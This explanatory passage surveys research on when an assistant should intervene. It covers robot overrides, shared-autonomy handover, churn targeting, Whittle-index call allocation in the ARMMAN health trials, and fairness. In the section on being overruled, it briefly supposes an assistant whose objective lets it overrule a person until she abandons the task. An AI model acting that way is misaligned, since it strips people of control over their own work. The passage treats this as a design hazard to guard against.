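In the study with people, 20 players each played out 30 positions against a computer model, for a total of 600 games. Ten of each player's positions came after the engine's move, ten after a move chosen for someone of that player's strength, and ten after a typical human move. For players rated below 2000, the moves chosen for their level did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), and in the weakest group they led the engine's moves by more than 35 per cent. In the strongest group there was no difference between the engine's moves and those chosen for the player's level.

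These effects are much larger than the simulated ones because Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 per cent. With typical differences of 0.3 to 2.5 per cent, they would have needed tens of thousands of games. The study shows that the engine's move can be a bad choice for a weaker player, but not that this happens often. The model's predictions were also inaccurate for people at both ends of the scale, since it predicted a similar advantage at every level.

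The players also never experienced an override. Each game began after the assistant's move, so nobody had a plan interrupted or a chance to reject the move. The result is about which move helps most once it has been played, so we can't infer from it how people would react to losing control of their own game.

### What people think of being overruled

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did test that reaction in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*. Participants steered a robot across a frozen lake on a grid of 64 squares. Some squares were slippery and would drop the robot into a hole, and fog hid part of the lake. People judged correctly whether a square was slippery 40 per cent of the time in the fog and 90 per cent elsewhere. The robot was right 75 per cent of the time everywhere, so it judged better than people only in the fog.

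In the first study, with 30 participants, the robot either never stepped in, blocked moves it considered bad, or replaced them with its own. In some rounds it also explained why. Teams scored highest when the robot replaced moves and lowest when it never stepped in. But most participants gave their top ranking to the robot that blocked moves and explained why, and their lowest to the one that replaced moves without explanation. Explanations made people like the robot more but had no significant effect on the scores.

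In the second study, with 28 new participants, the robot estimated how willing each person was to comply and used that estimate to choose how to step in. This version scored higher than the fixed rules, and 68 per cent of the participants included in the analysis liked it best. So the trade-off between performance and goodwill can be smaller than it appeared in the first study, at least in a game where the robot can adapt to each player.

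Natarajan and colleagues warn that a robot that only ever takes control may do better in the short term but lose its users in the long run. They didn't measure this, because each person played just two rounds with each robot and nobody could leave. The warning matters most for an assistant that can do the task well alone. If it earns the same reward for finishing alone, losing the person hardly changes the reward it can expect, and nothing in its objective stops it from overruling her until she gives up. A designer who wants her to stay involved has to reward the assistant separately for keeping her involved.

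### When the person is present but not paying attention

In the chain model, the assistant always does better if the patient stays. With shared control, a person who stays but performs badly can be worse than one who leaves. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues describe a drone that has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert human operator succeeds with 90 per cent of photos, a tired one with 30 per cent, and the drone's own controller with 60 per cent. Every failed attempt uses fuel, which carries a penalty of 20.

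The planner can't observe whether the operator is tired, so it infers this from her photos. If it assigns probability q to her being alert, her chance of a good photo is 0.3 + 0.6q, which is above the controller's 0.6 when q is above one half. Suppose q starts at 0.9. One bad photo lowers it to 0.56, because a tired operator is seven times as likely as an alert one to take a bad photo. A second lowers it to 0.16. Ignoring any further tiring between photos, the planner should keep her in control after the first bad photo and take over after the second.

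The assistant should be more cautious when it can't easily change its choice of operator. If it has to choose one operator for all the attempts at a place, the average penalty for failed photos is 2 with an alert human, 13 with the controller and 47 with a tired human. Human control is then better only if q is above 0.75. A driver who takes over a car for a whole stretch of road is closer to this case than to one where the choice is easy to change.

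In simulations, the planner that learned from results used less fuel than either one that assumed operators tire after a fixed number of tasks or one that ignored the results. Operators in this example never recover, even while they rest. Once the planner has enough evidence that the operator is tired, handing control back has no benefit, so the assistant has in effect ended her part in the task. If rest did restore her, it could be worth letting the controller handle a few easy photos first, so that she is alert for a hard one.

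*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to several robots that share one human. Each robot bids the value of human control minus the value of acting alone, plus a bonus for what the system would learn about the operator. A robot that can do well alone bids low even if the human would also do the job well.

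The operator's attention can also depend on what the system asks of her. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), an early example, models her mental state as a Markov decision process in which events such as requests for attention can change that state. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes her engagement, and who holds the initiative, in the state the assistant uses for planning. As engagement falls, the best policy may be to wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, and the planner accounts for how each choice affects later engagement. For instance, it might ask her to confirm a decision it could make itself, to keep her attentive for one it can't. The paper is a short outline that leaves its proofs and experiments to a longer version, so it doesn't show how well such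 a planner would work.

This problem is hardest for cars that drive themselves part of the time, because the driver may have to take over within seconds. Costen, Rigter and colleagues criticize two earlier models of it. In one, by Basich and colleagues, the car drives until safety is at risk and then hands over to the driver. In the other, by Wray and colleagues, the driver may or may not be engaged, and the car can beep to find out. Both models assume that a driver who takes over drives perfectly.

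An example with invented numbers shows why it is dangerous for a self-driving car to assume that its driver will always take over when asked. The car is approaching roadworks it can't handle. Stopping gently now loses 2, because it delays the passengers. Asking the driver to take over loses nothing if she responds, but if she doesn't, the car has to brake hard in its lane, which loses 5. Asking is better than stopping if the probability that she responds is above 0.6. If the car could no longer stop in time after an unanswered request and would crash, at a loss of 1,000, that probability would have to be above 0.998. A car that assumes the driver always responds will ask in both cases, however unlikely she is to respond.

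The result changes if the car asks earlier, while it can still stop gently. The worst outcome of asking is then a loss of 2, the same as from stopping, so asking can't do worse, however unlikely the driver is to respond. How long the safe stop remains available therefore matters most, and a car that detects the roadworks sooner needs much less information about its driver. But some early requests will turn out to be unnecessary, and if drivers learn to ignore them, as in the model of redundant advice, fewer will respond when the car can no longer stop safely.

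## Whom should the assistant help when it cannot help everyone?

So far, the assistant has had one person to help and a fixed cost for each intervention. A charity with a handful of callers and thousands of people on its list has to choose whom to call, because calling one person means not calling another. It could start with the people most likely to leave, or with the people whose chance of leaving would fall most if it called them.

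### Risk and response

Suppose the assistant can help two of these four people:

| | Chance of leaving without help | Chance of leaving with help | Change due to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Chloe | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Dev | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

If nobody gets help, 2.30 people leave on average. Helping the two at highest risk, Ana and Ben, raises this to 2.35, because Ana is just as likely to leave and the message annoys Ben, making him more likely to leave. Helping Chloe and Dev lowers it to 1.90. Even with unlimited messages, the assistant should help only Chloe and Dev, since helping all four gives 1.95.

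Organisations often rank people by their risk of leaving because risk is easier to estimate than the effect of help. A company can see who left, but not what each person would have done with a different message. To estimate the effect, it has to help some people at random and compare them with similar people it didn't help. Estimating a group's chance of leaving to within five percentage points takes about 400 people if the chance is near one half. Estimating the effect of help with the same precision takes about 1,500, half of them helped and half not.

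### Ascarza's two experiments

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested whether companies should target the customers most likely to leave. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to the renewal notices of a random group of members. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. The two experiments included more than 14,000 customers in total, according to Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021).

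Ascarza then estimated how strongly different kinds of customer responded, using random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Customers' risk of leaving had little relation to their response. At the phone company, the time since customers' last activity predicted who would leave but not who would respond to the offer. The amount of data they used did predict their response. Harvard Business Review also describes an arts organisation, based on a real one, where a gift made recent visitors more likely to renew but made people who hadn't visited for a long time less likely to, perhaps because it reminded them how little they used their membership.

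According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, targeting by response reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk. Targeting by risk sometimes made more customers leave. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these figures come from simulations on the experimental data. They therefore depend on how well the model estimated each customer's response.

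Later marketing studies mostly agree with Ascarza. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a randomised test of a message that encouraged customers to learn more about a company's services. The message had almost no effect on customers who were likely to stay, and tended to do more harm than good among those likely to leave. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the best policy messaged only 6.47 per cent of customers and still improved retention. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the extra profit from an offer, net of its cost. In two field experiments, this was more profitable than competing methods.

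Helping the people most likely to leave can still work. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) predicted which women were likely to stop engaging with a health phone line in India. Using these predictions to choose whom to help raised engagement measures by 61 per cent in a pilot. This shows that help can work for people at high risk, but it doesn't show that they were the best people to choose.

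The two rankings agree if, for example, help always halves a person's chance of leaving. That chance then falls by 0.4 for someone at 0.8 but by only 0.05 for someone at 0.1, so the assistant should help the person at higher risk. Ascarza's results suggest that a designer should test this assumption before relying on it.

### A price for each person

Marketing experiments of this kind usually involve one offer and one outcome. A charity that makes calls every week must also consider what people will do later, including those it doesn't call this week. The standard model for this is the restless multi-armed bandit. Each person is a separate Markov decision process with two actions, help and withhold, and the assistant can help at most K of the N people at each step. "Restless" means people's states can change even when the assistant leaves them alone.

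Finding the best policy for all N people together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations of their states grows exponentially. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed considering each person separately. Imagine paying the assistant a subsidy λ every time it withholds help from this person. With a large enough subsidy, withholding is the better choice. The Whittle index of the person's current state s is the smallest subsidy at which the two choices are equally good:

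W(s) = min{λ : Q_λ(s, withhold) = Q_λ(s, help)}.

Here Q_λ is the value, including the subsidy, of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. At each step, the assistant helps the K people with the highest indices. This policy isn't always optimal, but *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that its long-run average reward approaches the best possible as the number of people grows.

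In the running example, the Whittle index is the same as the break-even cost. Adding λ to the assistant's total for every day it withholds leads to the same choices as subtracting λ for every day it helps, because the two totals differ only by a constant. The index is therefore highest at s_4, and it is 0 at s_0 and s_5, where help changes nothing. If the app has one patient at each level and can help only one today, it should help the patient at s_4, even though everyone from s_0 to s_4 is certain to quit without help.

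The minimum benefit that a limit on help implies is roughly the index of the last person on the week's list. A charity can compare this minimum with the cost of hiring another caller.

The index has the same weakness as a single assistant that discounts the future. In the 21-step chain where a holding policy was best, the index is 1.54 at s_1 but 0.35 at s_2. An assistant that ranks people by this index would rescue someone from the edge of quitting and then turn to others until she was back at the edge.

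### Why the future affects the ranking

How much a call helps the following week isn't enough to rank people, because some would soon come back on their own. Suppose Asha and Meera have both stopped listening to a weekly health message, and the charity gains 1 for each week a woman listens. A woman who is listening has an 80 per cent chance of listening the next week too, with or without a call. The discount factor is 0.9.

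| | Chance of returning next week without a call | With a call | Value of getting her back | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
| Meera | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.38 |

A call raises Meera's chance of listening next week by 35 percentage points and Asha's by 30, so an assistant that considered only next week would call Meera. But Meera will probably return soon without a call, while Asha could be gone for months. Getting Asha back is therefore worth 2.70 weeks of listening, compared with 1.22 for Meera, and the index correctly ranks Asha first. Her index is 0.9 × 0.30 × 2.70, the discounted value of the extra chance that she returns.

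Risk still matters when people can come back, because it determines how long the benefit of a call lasts. Mate and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that mixed people who return on their own with people who may leave for good. Choosing whom to call by looking only at the next step could do worse than choosing at random, while the Whittle index did consistently well.

### The trials with ARMMAN

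The Indian charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Each message lasts a minute or two, and the messages continue until the child is a year old. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of the women to sort out problems and encourage them to listen.

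In the trials, a woman counted as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The researchers compared the number of engaged women each week with the number at the start, and added up the shortfalls. A woman who stops listening in week 3 of a seven-week trial and never returns adds five to the total. These "engagement drops" are therefore a count of lost weeks of listening rather than of women.

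Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks in 2021. Health workers called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, choosing them by Whittle index in one and by date of enrolment in the other. The third group got no calls unless a woman asked for one. A later trial divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. Two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, based on different ways of estimating the index, and the third got none.

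| Trial and method | Women in group | Engagement drops prevented | Share of the control group's drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, by date of enrolment | 7,668 | 101 | 5% |
| First trial, Whittle index | 7,668 | 622 | 32% |
| Second trial, index from two-stage learning | 3,000 | 181 | 10% |
| Second trial, index from decision-focused learning | 3,000 | 560 | 31% |

Two-stage learning first predicts, as accurately as possible, how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, then calculates the index from those predictions. Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on how much listening the resulting calls would produce. Under this second method, a small error about a woman near the cut-off can matter more than a large error about a woman who would never be near the top of the list.

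The evidence that the index works better than making no calls is fairly good, but it is weaker for the comparison with a simple list ordered by date of enrolment. In the first trial, the difference from no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), while the difference from the list was borderline (p = 0.098). *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) re-analysed the trial with a method that averages out some of the luck in who landed in which group, and estimated that the index had prevented 815 drops instead of 622.

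The second trial is also less clear than its totals suggest. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that whether one woman gets a call depends on everyone else's index, which breaks an assumption of the usual statistical tests. They compared the women who got calls with women in the control group whom the same method would have chosen. They couldn't establish that the two-stage calls helped on average over ten weeks, and the result for decision-focused calls was borderline.

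The benefit was clear for women whom the decision-focused method chose in the first weeks. This fits a method that ranks women by how much they would gain from a call. By the end of the trial, health workers had called 60 per cent of each treated group, so the later calls went to women with less to gain. The effect also seemed to last, since the benefits were larger over 25 weeks of follow-up.

None of these trials had a group in which health workers called the women at highest risk, so they don't directly test Ascarza's claim. In the first week of the first trial, every call in the index group went to a woman who wasn't listening, compared with 64 per cent of calls in the group called in order of enrolment date. The index therefore gave weight to risk as well as response. ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, and it has since served more than 350,000 mothers.

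### Did the calls improve health?

More listening is useful only if it helps the women or their babies. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 60,464 women and later asked some of them about health and baby care. Calls increased listening, but the researchers couldn't establish a difference in the answers. Their final comparison kept only the 218 women in the called group whose listening had risen relative to others, and matched them with women who got no call. Selecting people by how well they did after the call can make the call look more effective than it was.

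A second trial, which Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Listenership*, enrolled 34,453 women in three successive cohorts. Listening rose by 3.6 per cent among women chosen for a call and fell by 8.5 per cent among similar women in the control group. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in then asked about her knowledge and habits. The paper highlights three results from the first two cohorts:

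| Answer | Control group | Called group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The paper describes all three as statistically significant, although the p-value for iron is above the usual 0.05 limit. It lists 22 comparisons for these cohorts, so about one would probably fall below that limit by chance. A standard correction for 22 tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the three is that low. The third cohort showed no significant difference, and the researchers suggest that its members were already listening more.

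The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers knew more, but a mother who correctly reported a weight of 2.3 kg got no credit. In both groups, 99 per cent of mothers said they knew their baby's weight. The difference could therefore mean that the called group had heavier babies, which would be an important benefit if the calls caused it.

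However, the two groups may not have been fully comparable. The survey included women in the called group only if they had answered the health worker's call (3,469 of 4,495 had). Nobody had called the control group, so the researchers couldn't exclude women who wouldn't have answered. Women who answer the phone may also be more likely to take their tablets. The researchers matched women on their Whittle index, which reduces this problem only if the index captures that difference.

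### People the assistant never tries to help

An assistant that decides someone is beyond help may never find out that it was wrong. If the assistant thinks a call won't bring Asha back, it doesn't call her. She stays away, and her record looks the same as that of someone a call couldn't have helped. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, because none of it shows what happens after a call.

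Mate and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They pooled data from women with similar behaviour, but for a few groups they still had no record of what happened after a call, so they filled in the missing values with a rule of thumb. ARMMAN's later health trials excluded any woman who hadn't answered a message in the previous four weeks, to avoid dead phone numbers. This is a sensible way to save calls, but the trials therefore can't show whether a call would bring back someone who has stopped answering altogether.

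One remedy is an exploration quota, a share of help that the assistant gives at random, whatever the ranking. In the first ARMMAN trial, calls chosen by index prevented about 0.39 engagement drops each, and calls made by date of enrolment prevented about 0.06. Suppose the charity assigned 11 of its 225 weekly calls, about 5 per cent, at random, and these did only as well as the calls made by date of enrolment. As a rough estimate, each week's calls would then prevent just under four fewer drops, out of about 89. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the random calls would replace those at the bottom of the list.

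The charity can use those 11 calls a week to test whether one group responds to calls. If women in that group never return without a call, and the charity calls 60 of them over six weeks and none returns, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 would respond. Testing 30 such groups separately would take more than three years, so the charity would have to combine groups or set aside more calls.

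The charity also needs to leave some people near the top of the list uncalled, so that it can compare them with those it calls and see whether calls still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a way to do this for a subscription business. Subscribers at higher risk of leaving had a higher chance of getting an offer, but never more than 50 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of subscribers had a chance below 2 per cent. In simulations, fewer people left under this policy than when everyone had the same chance of an offer, and the policy still gave a correct estimate of the average effect. If the offer works well, a 50 per cent cap means that half of the people who most need it go without. A 90 per cent cap would leave out fewer of them, but it would take longer to detect a change in how well the offer works.

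### When one group gets less help

Ranking people by response can also leave out those who are already disadvantaged. A woman who shares her husband's phone may miss a health worker's call, so calls to women like her will seem less effective. ARMMAN's prediction model uses factors including education, income and phone ownership, so it can learn this pattern. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the index selected women from only four of the 40 groups, while calling by date of enrolment reached 20. Mate and colleagues present this as evidence that the index is selective, but it also means that most groups got no calls under the index that week.

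Small differences in response can exclude a group completely. Suppose 500 women own a phone and 500 share one, and the charity can make 100 calls. Among phone owners, the benefit of a call falls evenly from 0.40 weeks of listening for the most responsive woman to 0 for the least. Among women who share a phone, it falls from 0.30 to 0. The hundredth most responsive phone owner still gains 0.32 weeks, more than any woman who shares a phone, so all 100 calls go to phone owners, for a total gain of 36 weeks.

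If the charity gives each group 50 calls, the total gain is 33.25 weeks, about 8 per cent less. The fairness constraint causes only a modest loss in this example because the equal split replaces the least useful calls to phone owners with the most useful calls to the other women. The charity could get the same result by counting each week of listening by a woman who shares a phone as worth one third more. An explicit weight makes the choice easier to debate, because people can argue about whether the messages matter more to poorer women or whether every woman's week should count equally.

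An equal split of calls isn't always fairest. If women who share a phone can't answer during working hours, calling in the evening may help them more than a larger quota of daytime calls. A quota also doesn't help if the prediction model is wrong about who in the group would benefit, which is most likely where the model has little data on past calls.

Withholding help is easier to justify when people still get something useful. In the ARMMAN trials, every woman kept receiving the automated messages, whatever her index. In the first trial, any woman could also request a call by ringing the charity and hanging up. This gave women a way to challenge the assistant's judgement, but their requests led to fewer than a tenth as many calls as the charity initiated. A woman who has lost interest or can't get hold of a phone is also unlikely to ask.

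### When leaving is the right choice

Some people have good reasons to leave, but a ranking can count their departures as failures to prevent. Verma and colleagues list loss of pregnancy among the reasons interviewers couldn't complete the health survey with some women. A woman who has had a miscarriage may find a weekly message about her baby's development painful. If she stops listening, ARMMAN's model counts her as not engaged, just like a woman who has lost interest. A call urging her to listen again could do harm, even if she started listening again.

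Targeting by response reduces this problem in some cases and worsens it in others. If a call would make no difference to a woman, she gets a low index and the health worker leaves her alone. But if she is easily persuaded, her index may be high, because the assistant earns the same reward for every woman who resumes listening. The arts organisation has a similar problem with members who never visit. A gift that reminds them to cancel loses the organisation money, but it may save them from paying for something they don't use.

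The assistant could ask people why they are leaving and stop counting the departure as a loss when they have a good reason. For the woman who has lost a pregnancy, it would end the messages and perhaps offer a different kind of support. A health worker can learn the reason in conversation, which is one advantage of a live call over another automated message. But the charity has to record the answer and change the woman's status, or the same model may put her back on next month's list.
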